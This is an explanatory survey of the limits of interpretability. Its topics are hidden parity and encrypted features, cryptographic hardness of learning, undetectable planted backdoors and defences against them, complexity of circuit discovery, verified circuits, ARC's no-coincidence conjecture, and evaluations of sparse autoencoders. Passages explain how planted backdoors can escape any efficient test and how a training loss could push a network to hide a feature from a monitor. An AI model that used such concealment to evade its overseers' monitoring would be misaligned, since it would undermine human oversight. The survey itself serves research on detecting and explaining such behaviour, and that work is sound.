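A decoder can be very small and still hard to find. Suppose 100 on-off neurons encode a feature as a parity, meaning the feature is present when an odd number of neurons in a secret group are on. Someone who knows the group can decode the feature by counting the group's active neurons, but someone searching for the group by trial and error might have to try 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possibilities.

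Someone with a little over 100 labelled inputs could find the group by solving linear equations. But if a tenth of the labels are wrong, no known method stays efficient as the number of neurons grows. This problem is called learning parities with noise, and some cryptography relies on the assumption that it is hard.

An interpreter who can see the weights may not need to decode the activations. If the next layer reads the feature by counting the neurons in the group, its weights from those neurons are nonzero and its weights from the others are zero, which reveals the group. But trained networks rarely have such tidy weights, and a person who builds a network can disguise them. In those cases, how hard it is to explain a circuit from its weights is a separate question.

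### Functions that are hard to learn

The public-key variant suggests a more troubling design, in which one layer encrypts a feature and a later layer decrypts it. The decoder and its private key are therefore somewhere in the weights, but an interpreter who studies only the activations between the two layers would not find the feature. Results from learning theory give some reason to doubt that training on examples would produce such a decoder.

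These results usually concern PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A PAC learner receives random labeled examples and must, with high probability, return a rule that is wrong on only a small share of new examples. Klivans and Sherstov prove in *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* that PAC learning is hard for a simple kind of two-layer network. A halfspace is the set of inputs for which a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so a single on-off neuron can test for it. An input lies in the intersection of several halfspaces if all their neurons are on.

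The theorem covers intersections of n^ε halfspaces in n dimensions, for any fixed ε > 0. With n = 10,000 and ε = ½, such an intersection is an AND of 100 neurons. An efficient learner for this class would give an efficient way to solve a version of the shortest vector problem, where the task is to find the shortest arrow between two points of a high-dimensional grid when it is much shorter than arrows in other directions. Many cryptographers believe that problem is hard.

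1. Anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits and so produce as many labelled examples as they like, each consisting of an encrypted bit and the bit itself.
2. A learner that receives these examples returns a rule that predicts the bit behind new encrypted messages. It has broken the system without the private key.
3. For two encryption systems by Regev, an intersection of n^ε halfspaces can carry out the decryption. A learner for such intersections would therefore break these systems.
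4. Regev had proved that breaking them would solve the grid problem.

The learner may return its rule in any form, so using a larger or deeper network does not avoid the result. According to *Improved Hardness of Intersections of Halfspaces*, Klivans and Sherstov later strengthened the result so that it needs only a fixed power of log n halfspaces. Earlier work, summarised in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014), reached a similar conclusion for constant-depth networks of on-off neurons, assuming that problems such as breaking RSA are hard.

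*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) points out that training on labelled examples is itself a learning algorithm. So if no efficient learner can learn a function, efficient training cannot produce a network that computes it when the function enters training only through the labels. In Kaneko's experiments, four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters learned a hidden rule of a learnable kind but stayed at chance on a cryptographically hard rule of the same general form.

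This weakens the worry about ordinary training, but the argument has three gaps. The first is that the theorem uses encrypted messages as examples, and a function that is hard to learn from them may be easy to learn from other data. Training text could also state a key or procedure outright, so the model would not have to infer it from labels.

A second gap is that encryption need not be hard to learn, because its formula is public and only decryption requires a secret. The formula for gˣ mod p is also public, and a learner with it built in would need no examples. Cryptography therefore doesn't explain why transformers struggle with modular arithmetic, and hardness of learning doesn't rule out Marshall and Kirchner's original network.

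Finally, training adjusts all layers together. A network that only has to copy one bit from its input to its output computes a very simple function, but its middle layers could use any code that the later layers can reverse. The theorem applies to learning a given decryption function, whereas here training could set both the encoding and the decoding. A plain code would give the same output with less computation, so an ordinary loss does not favour a scrambled one. A loss that penalised the network whenever a monitor could read a certain feature might do so.

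### Networks that someone builds on purpose

None of this protects against a person who sets the weights directly or otherwise interferes with training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, they can plant behaviour that no efficient test detects, in some cases even if the test has full access to the weights.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who must recognise at run time when an input triggers planted behaviour, assuming the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. They prove that if a class of functions can be learned efficiently, triggers can also be detected efficiently. The reverse does not hold, and detection is easier than learning for decision trees of moderate size. For general circuits of moderate size,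 they show under a cryptographic assumption that no efficient defence works in every case.

### What training does in typical cases

Marshall and Kirchner acknowledge that the average-case hardness of decoding neural network codes is unknown. The average case is easy to define for the discrete logarithm, since x is a random whole number and p comes from a known family of primes. For language models, defining it would require a mathematical description of the networks that training typically produces, which depend on the architecture, the data and the training method. Nobody has a description accurate enough to prove a theorem about average-case hardness.

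Linear probes find many features in trained models, which Marshall and Kirchner call "moderately surprising" for networks whose neurons are nonlinear. But these successes include only features that a researcher thought to look for or that a tool such as a sparse autoencoder could detect. When a probe for a feature fails, the network may not have computed the feature at that layer, or may represent it in a form the probe cannot read. A more powerful probe helps only up to a point, because a sufficiently powerful one could itself compute the feature from any information about the input that the layer retains.

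## How hard it is to find and check an explanation of a computation

Someone who can identify every feature in a network may still not know how the network uses them. Suppose a language model refuses to answer a question about a French contract. Researchers might find features for "French", "contract law" and "request for advice" in its layers without knowing which of them led to the refusal or through which neurons. Theorists have defined such questions as formal problems and worked out how the time to solve them grows with the size of the network. These problems assume that the researcher knows every weight and can run the network on any input, so the difficulty comes only from the number of possibilities.

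### Explaining one decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies models that take on-off inputs and answer yes or no. For example, a mail filter might mark a message as spam if at least two of three conditions hold: the sender is unknown, there is a link, and the text mentions money. One might ask three questions about a message that meets all three conditions.

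- **Smallest change.** Given a number s, is there an input that differs from this one in at most s places and gets the other answer? Here one change is not enough, but two are.
- **Smallest sufficient reason.** Is there a set of at most s input values that fixes the answer, whatever the other inputs are? "Unknown sender" and "link" are such a set, because the message is spam with or without the money.
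- **Counting completions.** If some inputs are fixed, how many settings of the others give a yes? With an unknown sender, three of the four settings do.

We can answer all three questions by trying the eight possible messages. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰ possibilities, too many to try, and whether a faster method exists depends on the type of model. The table covers three types. A decision diagram is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions in which no question appears twice on any path. A single-layer perceptron compares one weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. A multilayer network has layers of ReLU neurons between its inputs and its output.

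| Question | Decision diagram | Single-layer perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, are easy to check. One setting of the other inputs that changes the output is enough to show that a proposed reason is not sufficient. Nobody knows a similarly short way to confirm that a reason is sufficient.

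Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains questions of the form "is there an A such that, for every B, a certain test succeeds?" For a sufficient reason, A is the set of input values that make up the reason, and B is a setting of the remaining inputs. Guessing A correctly does not help much, because checking the guess is itself coNP-complete. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Most theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ contains harder problems than NP, and that counting is harder still.

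### What a hidden layer changes

In a single-layer perceptron, each input makes a fixed contribution to the sum, so one can find the smallest change that reverses the output by ranking the inputs and flipping the most important ones first. Suppose the weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1, all four inputs are on, and the output is yes if the sum is at least 6. Switching off the first input lowers the sum from 11 to 6, which is still a yes. Switching off the second as well lowers it to 3, which is a no. The smallest change is two inputs, and no other pair needs checking.

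This ranking fails when the effect of one input depends on others. Barceló and colleagues prove this with a problem about graphs. Suppose a town wants to place guards at street corners so that every street has a guard on at least one end. Build a network with one on-off input per corner, whose output is on if every street has a guard. ReLU neurons can do this because they can compute any combination of AND, OR and NOT. If no corner has a guard, the output is off, and the smallest number of inputs that must change to turn it on equals the smallest number of guards that covers the town. Finding that number is NP-hard, so finding the smallest change is NP-hard too, even for a network with only a few layers.

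Barceló and colleagues call one type of model more interpretable than another if the same question falls into a lower complexity class when asked about the first. By this measure, a multilayer network is less interpretable than both simpler models, and which of those two is more interpretable depends on the question. Counting is hard even for a perceptron, although an efficient algorithm can approximate the count. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can approximate it for multilayer networks.

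They don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. A perceptron with 10,000 inputs and irregular weights scores well in the table, but nobody could understand its weights at a glance.

### The smallest circuit

The explanations so far mention only inputs and outputs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) study how hard it is to find explanations that refer to the neurons inside a multilayer network. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons, and it is sufficient if it gives the network's output when all other neurons are switched off. The problem is to decide whether a sufficient circuit with at most s neurons exists.

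If the circuit has to work on only one input, the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit by running it once, but a network with 10,000 neurons has about 2 × 10³⁹ possible circuits of 12 neurons. If the circuit has to work on all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, since it has the form "is there a circuit such that, for every input, the outputs agree?"

Interpretability researchers usually require a circuit to agree with the model on a list of, say, 1,000 prompts. Checking a circuit then takes 1,000 runs, so the problem stays in NP. But the circuit may fail on prompts not on the list, as some of the pronoun circuits from weight-sparse transformers did.

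Adolfi and colleagues prove hardness by reduction from the clique problem, which asks whether a party has c guests who all know one another. The following version shows how the reduction works for c = 4. Assume that at least six pairs of guests know each other, since otherwise the answer is no.

1. Build a network with one input, which is on. The first hidden layer has one neuron per guest, and each copies the input.
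2. The second hidden layer has one neuron for every pair of guests who know each other. It computes ReLU(a + b − 1) from the two guests' neurons, so it is on only if both of them are on.
3. The output is on if at least six pair neurons are on, because four people form six pairs.
4. Ask for a circuit of at most ten hidden neurons that keeps the output on. It needs at least six pair neurons, which leaves room for at most four guest neurons. A pair neuron works only if both of its guests are in the circuit. Six pairs among at most four guests must be all the pairs there are, so these four guests all know one another.
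5. In the other direction, four guests who all know one another give such a circuit with their six pairs.

A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also solve the clique problem, which is NP-hard.

### If the circuit is known to be small

Researchers often expect a circuit to have only a dozen or so parts, which might make the search easy. Parameterized complexity studies such cases by measuring how running time depends on a small number, such as the number of parts, separately from the size of the whole problem. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the small number affects only a multiplying factor in the running time and not the power to which the problem's size is raised.

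Placing the guards is an example. Every street needs a guard on at least one end, so a search can take any unguarded street, try a guard at each end in turn, and repeat with the next unguarded street. With ten guards, this takes at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts, however large the town. Nobody knows a comparable method for cliques. Among 1,000 guests there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. Even the best known methods take time that grows as a power of the number of guests, and that power increases with the size of the group.

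Problems that are at least as hard as the clique problem in this sense are called W[1]-hard, and theorists believe that they are not fixed-parameter tractable. Adolfi and colleagues show that many circuit problems are W[1]-hard. In the reduction, the number of neurons in the circuit, here ten, depends only on the size of the clique, and the network has one input, one output, two hidden layers and weights of 1. Only the total number of neurons in the network is large, so assuming that any of the other quantities is small does not help.

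Barceló and colleagues use a similar analysis to compare shallow and deep networks. The small number is now the number of changed inputs, and the precision of the weights is limited. If a certain hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse, finding the smallest change is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. This agrees with the common view that deep networks are harder to interpret, though the gap between 6 and 36 layers is wide.

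### Almost the smallest circuit

Finding a circuit close to the minimum size can be as hard as finding the smallest one. Suppose an efficient algorithm always found a circuit with at most five more neurons than necessary. One could give it a network made of six separate copies of the original, with an output that is on only if all six copies are on. A circuit for this network has to contain a circuit for each copy. With at most five unnecessary neurons in total, at least one of the six circuits must have none, so the algorithm would have found a smallest circuit for the original network. Adolfi and colleagues rule out this and other forms of efficient approximation for many of the problems they study, including getting within any chosen percentage of the minimum and succeeding only with high probability.

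They also find that some weaker goals are feasible. One is finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. To find one, one can list the neurons in any order and consider removing them one by one. The network works at the start and fails once every neuron is gone, so at some point removing a single neuron breaks it. Testing the halfway point shows which half to search next, and repeating this takes about 20 tests for a million neurons.

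The result can still contain hundreds of thousands of unnecessary neurons. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish four guarantees, and illustrate them with a network that has two on-off inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = (x₁ xor x₂), v₆ = 0

The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. Everything except v₁ cancels, so the output always equals x₂. In the table, N is the number of components.

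| Guarantee | What breaks the circuit | Example | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing one particular component | v₁ to v₅ | about log N |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component | v₁, v₂, v₃ | up to about N² |
| Subset-minimal | removing any component or group | v₂, v₄ | about N, under a condition |
| Smallest | no smaller circuit works | v₁ | no efficient method known |

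The condition in the third row, monotonicity, means that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. One can then go through the components once, removing each one that the circuit works without. ACDC, a well-known tool for finding circuits in language models, similarly removes connections one at a time. The toy network is not monotone, since v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not.

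The example also casts doubt on small circuits as explanations. The circuit in the third row computes x₂ by combining x₁ with (x₁ xor x₂), while the one in the fourth row copies x₂. The actual network does both and cancels the surplus, so neither circuit describes everything it does.

### What satisfiability solvers show

All the hardness results above concern the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues name as a limitation of their work. In practice, networks are not trained to encode problems like the party guest list. The usual comparison is with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of on-off variables meets a list of conditions. It is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve instances from chip design with hundreds of thousands of variables. Each time a modern solver reaches a contradiction, it derives a new condition that excludes many other settings, and this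 works well when the conditions come from an orderly design.

The same programs can fail on much smaller problems. Asking whether 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes with no two sharing a hole takes only 380 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. The answer is obviously no, but a standard solver may not reach it in any practical amount of time. A solver's success depends on the instance having structure that its method can use.

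For circuits, there are reasons not to read the theorems as predictions of practical difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues point out that problems in NP can be translated into others that have good heuristics, so circuit researchers could benefit from decades of work on solvers. Trained networks may also be easier to search than the party network, where all guest neurons look alike and removing one gives almost no information about which group to keep. If a few neurons in a trained network contribute much more to a behaviour than the rest, even a simple method will find them.

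But the comparison is weak because the two kinds of tool return different things. A satisfiability solver that finishes returns either a solution that anyone can check or the result that none exists. A tool such as ACDC always returns a circuit, and the output doesn't show whether a much smaller circuit exists or whether this one fails on other inputs, so the tool's speed isn't evidence that the problem was easy. An ordinary solver also can't directly handle a requirement that must hold for every input, because it would need a separate set of conditions for each of exponentially many inputs. Researchers need a different tool to get guarantees about untested inputs.

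### Certifying a circuit by network verification

Network verification means proving that a network behaves as required on every input in a region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph in each pixel. This is hard because each ReLU neuron can be on or off, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A verifier first calculates upper and lower bounds for every neuron. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 0.3) is always on and behaves like a plain weighted sum. A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 0.5) could be on or off, so the verifier may have to examine the two cases separately. The running time depends mostly on how many neurons remain undecided.

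Hadad and colleagues apply this to circuits. They place a copy of the circuit next to the full network, feed both the same input, and use the verifier to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. Neurons outside the circuit keep a constant value, here 0. Starting with the full network, they remove one component at a time and keep the removal only if the verifier can still prove that the outputs stay within the tolerance.

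They compared this with the usual method, which tests each removal on sample inputs. The four tasks were recognising small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons for MNIST and image filters for the others.

| Task | Time, samples | Average size | Circuits that hold in the whole region | Time, verified | Average size |
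|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 50 min | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 10 min | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 17 min | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 3 min | 6.8 |

All verified circuits hold in the whole region by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, so the sampled circuits fail because they lack a few components. It is a little alarming that the sampled circuits fail so often, since the regions contain only small changes to inputs on which they work.

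In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to work for all values that the neurons outside it can take on inputs from a region. Setting those neurons to 0 is arbitrary, because the network may never produce that combination of values. Between 38 and 58 per cent of the circuits found by setting them to 0 met the stricter requirement. The stricter method took between 3 minutes and an hour and a half per circuit.

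The two requirements together also make the problem monotone if the region for the outside neurons includes the region for the inputs, and if any combination of values that the components can take separately counts as possible. A single pass through the components then gives a subset-minimal circuit.

Hadad and colleagues also compute lower bounds on the size of the smallest circuit. To do this, they look for blocking sets, groups of components that each have at least one member in every working circuit. If {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {4} are blocking sets, every working circuit needs at least two components, because no single component belongs to all three sets. If the verifier then confirms that 2 and 4 work, no smaller circuit exists. Finding the fewest components that include a member of every blocking set is NP-complete, but modern solvers can often do it quickly. In some runs, the size of the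 circuit found by the simple removal method matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit was possible. The experience with satisfiability solvers carries over here, at least for small networks.

The method works only on networks that the verifier can handle. Hadad and colleagues used standard networks from an annual verification competition, and they acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

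### Certifying that a circuit is stable

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) give up proofs about the network's behaviour so that their method works on larger models. They are concerned that a circuit can change when researchers replace a few of the examples that define the behaviour, even with equivalent ones. They run an existing circuit-finding tool on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. In their standard setting for images, each subset omits each example with a probability of 60 per cent. The method certifies a component as part of the circuit if the tool chooses it in more than 95 per cent of cases, and as outside the circuit if the tool leaves it out equally often. It abstains on the rest and leaves them out of the final circuit.

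The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If someone changes one example, 60 per cent of the random subsets do not contain it and stay the same. The change can therefore affect at most 40 per cent of the subsets, and a component that the tool chose in more than 95 per cent of cases still has a majority of at least 55 per cent. In general, a component withstands r changes if

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ)/log p,

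where τ is the required share of votes and p is the chance of omitting an example. For τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the right side is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. With larger sets of examples, Anani and colleagues could omit more of them and reached 59 changes. The shares are estimates from 1,000 samples, which is why the guarantee comes with a confidence of 99.9 per cent. The calculation also leaves open whether a new run would abstain on a component, since 55 per cent is less than 95.

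Because the method needs only the output of an existing tool, it works for the image models ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 and the language model GPT-2 small. Anani and colleagues reused intermediate results to keep the running time to about 2.4 times that of a single run. On a task where GPT-2 must choose the correct one of two names, the certified circuit used 13 per cent of the connections, compared with 30 per cent for the ordinary circuit, and both had perfect accuracy.

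This certificate covers only stability, so a tool that returned the same useless circuit every time would pass for any number of changes. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full ResNet-101 was right 7 per cent of the time and the certified circuits 94 per cent, which Anani and colleagues take as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. But they tested the circuit for "crocodile" only on pictures of crocodiles, where a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100 per cent. A circuit that correctly classifies images that the network gets wrong also does not reproduce what the network does.

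### Whether a short explanation exists

A search for an explanation of a network's surprising behaviour can fail because the search is too slow or because no short explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that counts against the second possibility: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if they could not prove it.

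The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture about logic circuits, which are made of gates and are not parts of a neural network. The circuits are reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C maps 3r bits to 3r bits, and it has property P if no input ending in r zeros gives an output ending in r zeros.

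For r = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the outputs were random, about one in a million of these inputs, or about a million in total, would give an output that also ends in 20 zeros. The chance that a circuit has no such inputs would be roughly e^(−2²⁰), or 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with r² layers of r gates, each acting on three bits. For r = 20 there are fewer than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ of these circuits, so we would not expect any to have this property by chance. Some circuits do have it, such as one that flips every bit. It turns the final zeros into ones, and this short explanation is complete.

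The conjecture is that there is an efficient algorithm V, the verifier, which takes a circuit C and an advice string π and either accepts or rejects, such that

- for every C with property P, V accepts some π whose length is at most polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, V accepts no π at all.

The string π plays the part of the explanation. Without the second condition, V could accept everything.

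An explanation in this sense makes the property unsurprising but need not prove it. Consider a circuit that leaves the first r bits alone and scrambles the rest. This leaves only 2ʳ cases, each with a 2⁻ʳ chance of violating the property, so the property holds with probability about 1/e, or 37 per cent. V has to accept every circuit of this type that has the property, and it will probably also accept many that don't.

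Without this tolerance, V would have to reject every circuit that lacks the property, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists consider false. This is because one can turn any list of conditions into a reversible circuit that has property P exactly when no setting meets the conditions. (A footnote in ARC's post states this backwards.) The circuit reads a setting from its first r bits, leaves everything unchanged if the setting meets the conditions, and flips the last r bits if it doesn't.

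The main reason to believe the conjecture is the intuition behind Gowers's principle. ARC reports that some researchers share this intuition and others do not. There is also a little experimental support. Eric Neyman, who wrote the post, reports that small circuits with the property had very obvious structure that explained it. This is weak evidence about large circuits because any structure in them could be much better hidden.

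Deliberately scrambling a circuit doesn't necessarily produce a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose someone takes a circuit that has property P for an obvious reason and rewrites it until the reason is unrecognisable. The advice string can consist of the original circuit and a record of the rewriting, which V can check step by step. If the rewriting works like a one-way function, others may be unable to find this string, but the conjecture concerns only whether it exists.

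A more serious risk is that the formal statement fails to capture the intended idea. ARC had to abandon earlier versions. One used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but many random circuits do so anyway, and a verifier could try a few inputs without an explanation. The current version assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random rearrangements of their inputs. Jacob Hilton of ARC has written that if more than a tiny fraction of these circuits had property P, the conjecture would have to be dropped. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason than to be false for an uninteresting reason.

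ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody can completely rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. Researchers could still find a verifier that appears to work.

For neural networks, the surprising property is that a trained network makes far fewer errors than a random one. ARC wants a complete explanation of this, but people need not be able to read it. ARC suspects that the advice string can be roughly as long as the circuit, so for a model with a trillion weights it might be as large as the model. The explanation is meant for algorithms that would detect when a network produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason, or estimate the probability of very rare failures.

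The conjecture remains open. The forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* dates it to 2023 and notes that ARC's confidence in its research programme partly depends on it, although ARC had not worked on it directly for some time. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that a slightly weaker version, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger versions. ARC has moved to a related conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", which it can study on small networks with random weights. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, this principle states that whenever one can estimate a quantity by running a network on random inputs, an algorithm that works from the network's structure can estimate it at least as well.

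## How many features have been found in language models, and what researchers aim for

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find millions of directions in single layers of large language models. These counts can be compared only loosely with the theoretical limits, because it is unclear how many of the directions are features the models use. Researchers also disagree about whether to aim for a complete list of features.

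### Millions of directions

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2026) describes work from 2024 in which Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million directions on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of these directions were dead, meaning they practically never activated, which left about twelve million. One of these responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it. The twelve million include every live direction, whether or not anyone has worked out what it responds to, although Adler and Shavit call them "human interpretable".

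Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of a complete set of features. Claude could list all the London boroughs, for example, but the autoencoder had features for only about 60 per cent of them. The team estimated that finding all the features in all layers would take much more computation than training the model.

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applied the method to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million directions. The 2026 evaluations discussed below use smaller dictionaries, with about 16,000 to 131,000 directions, on models with public weights.

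### Eleven million features in 12,288 neurons

Adler and Shavit's bound implies that a layer of n neurons can compute O(n²/log n) features. GPT-3 has 12,288 neurons per layer, if each coordinate of the activations passed between layers counts as a neuron. Dividing the square of 12,288 (151 million) by the binary logarithm of 12,288 (13.6) gives about 11 million. The closeness of this figure to the twelve million directions in Claude 3 Sonnet is a coincidence.

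Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* considers two guesses, GPT-3's width and about 8,200. The formula gives 11 million for GPT-3's width and 5 million for 8,192 neurons. The comments use a cruder estimate, n² without the logarithm, which gives 67 million for 8,192 neurons, and conclude that 34 million directions is a reasonable number to look for.

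The constants that the formula leaves out make a larger difference. The table uses the exact counting argument with 8 bits per weight and a width of 12,288.

| Weights included | Parameter bits | Limit on computed features |
|---|---|---|
| One square matrix | 1.2 billion | 50 million |
| One transformer layer, about 12 such matrices | 14 billion | 530 million |
| The first 48 of GPT-3's 96 layers | 700 billion | 21 billion |

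The last row matters because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which later layers receive. A feature found in the middle of the network may therefore come from any earlier layer. Autoencoders for neighbouring layers will also find many of the same features, so adding up their counts would overcount the network's features.

A better count would not test the bound either, because the bound limits what an architecture can be trained to compute. A single trained network's count could fall above or below the limit without contradicting the theorem.

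The autoencoder's directions may also not correspond one-to-one to the network's features. A network could represent the date with 12 features for the months and 31 for the days. A large autoencoder might instead learn a separate direction for each of the 366 possible dates. It would then have more than eight times as many directions as the network has features, and each direction would have a clear description.

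The number of directions active at once is harder to reconcile with the theory than the total number of directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 directions on a layer of 2,304 neurons in the language model Gemma-2-2B. In one of their main comparisons, an average of 160 directions were active at once.

If these were the model's own features, with random directions and a strength of 1 when active, the interference in a linear reading would typically be √(160/2,304), or about 0.26. Most of the 160 active features would then pass a threshold of ½, but so would about 2,100 inactive ones. A later layer could do little with such readings. So the model may arrange its features so that those that occur together interfere less, or it may rely mainly on a few strong ones. It may also be that many of the 160 directions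 are not features that the model reads.

### What the autoencoders leave out

Researchers usually measure an autoencoder's accuracy by explained variance, which is 1 if the approximation is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always returning the average activations. A good autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B reached 0.85 with 160 active directions.

Even a small unexplained part of a model's activations can matter a great deal to the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the approximation from its 16-million-direction autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the approximation error is significant and "shows no signs of going away". The team also found the error hard to interpret, because nobody knows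 how small it must be for an autoencoder to be good enough for a given purpose.

An autoencoder can have a low error without having found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial 100-dimensional data with 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at once. They trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 directions and a target of 20 active at once, to match the data.

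When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of them. TopK allows exactly 20 active directions on every input, while BatchTopK allows an average of 20 across inputs. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit makes it harder for training to settle on a different set of directions.

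They then made some features thousands of times more common than others, as in real text. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the other three found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. This is a problem for safety research if the dangerous features are rare.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that features would be even harder to find in real activations, because real features are correlated. But their artificial layer is also unusually crowded. The calculation that gave a typical interference of 0.26 for Gemma-2-2B gives 0.45 for this layer, so the failure rates may not carry over to language models. The warning about explained variance does carry over, because TopK's success shows that the right directions could be found in data where other autoencoders achieved respectable explained variance with the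 wrong ones.

### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with ones they prevented from learning properly. In the mildest version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its starting value. They trained the autoencoders on 500 million tokens and evaluated them with four common tests. The scores below are for about 160 active directions.

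| Test | Ordinary training | Directions kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Can a language model's description predict when a direction activates? | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Can a single direction identify a known concept? | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Can one change a single fact and leave others alone? | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the second test. For the last test, researchers might transfer values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

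These results are less damaging to sparse autoencoders than they look, because "nearly random" is a little misleading. A direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its starting value can still gain an overlap of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting value, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only 0.02, and the closest of 73,728 random directions would overlap with a given feature by about 0.1. The constraint therefore leaves room to learn a lot. It also applies only to the decoder. The encoder, which determines when a direction activates, could learn freely, so it is not surprising that the activations had good descriptions.

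Stricter versions did worse on most tests. With the decoder completely frozen at random values, explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts was between 0.57 and 0.62. With the encoder frozen instead, only about 30 per cent of directions scored above 0.7 on the description test. The exception was identifying a known concept, where, with 225 active directions, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as ordinary training, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues explain that some of the tens of thousands of directions will match a concept by chance.

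Training therefore improves autoencoders, but most of these tests can't distinguish well-learned directions from poorly learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders. They suggest that anyone proposing a new type of autoencoder should show that it clearly outperforms the random versions.

### Whether the same features come back

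If an autoencoder discovers features that exist in the network, a second autoencoder should find them too. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training autoencoders on the same data from different random starting values (seeds). When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 directions on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of the directions recurred across seeds.

Later work makes this result less alarming. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Gerasimov and others, which found that the directions that change with the seed contribute little to the approximation and lie in small subspaces that do recur across seeds. Similarly, one person can describe positions on a map by distance north and east, and another by distance north-east and north-west. They use different directions but describe the same plane. If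 the same is true of autoencoders, the subspace is a property of the network but the choice of directions within it is arbitrary, so the number of directions partly reflects arbitrary choices.

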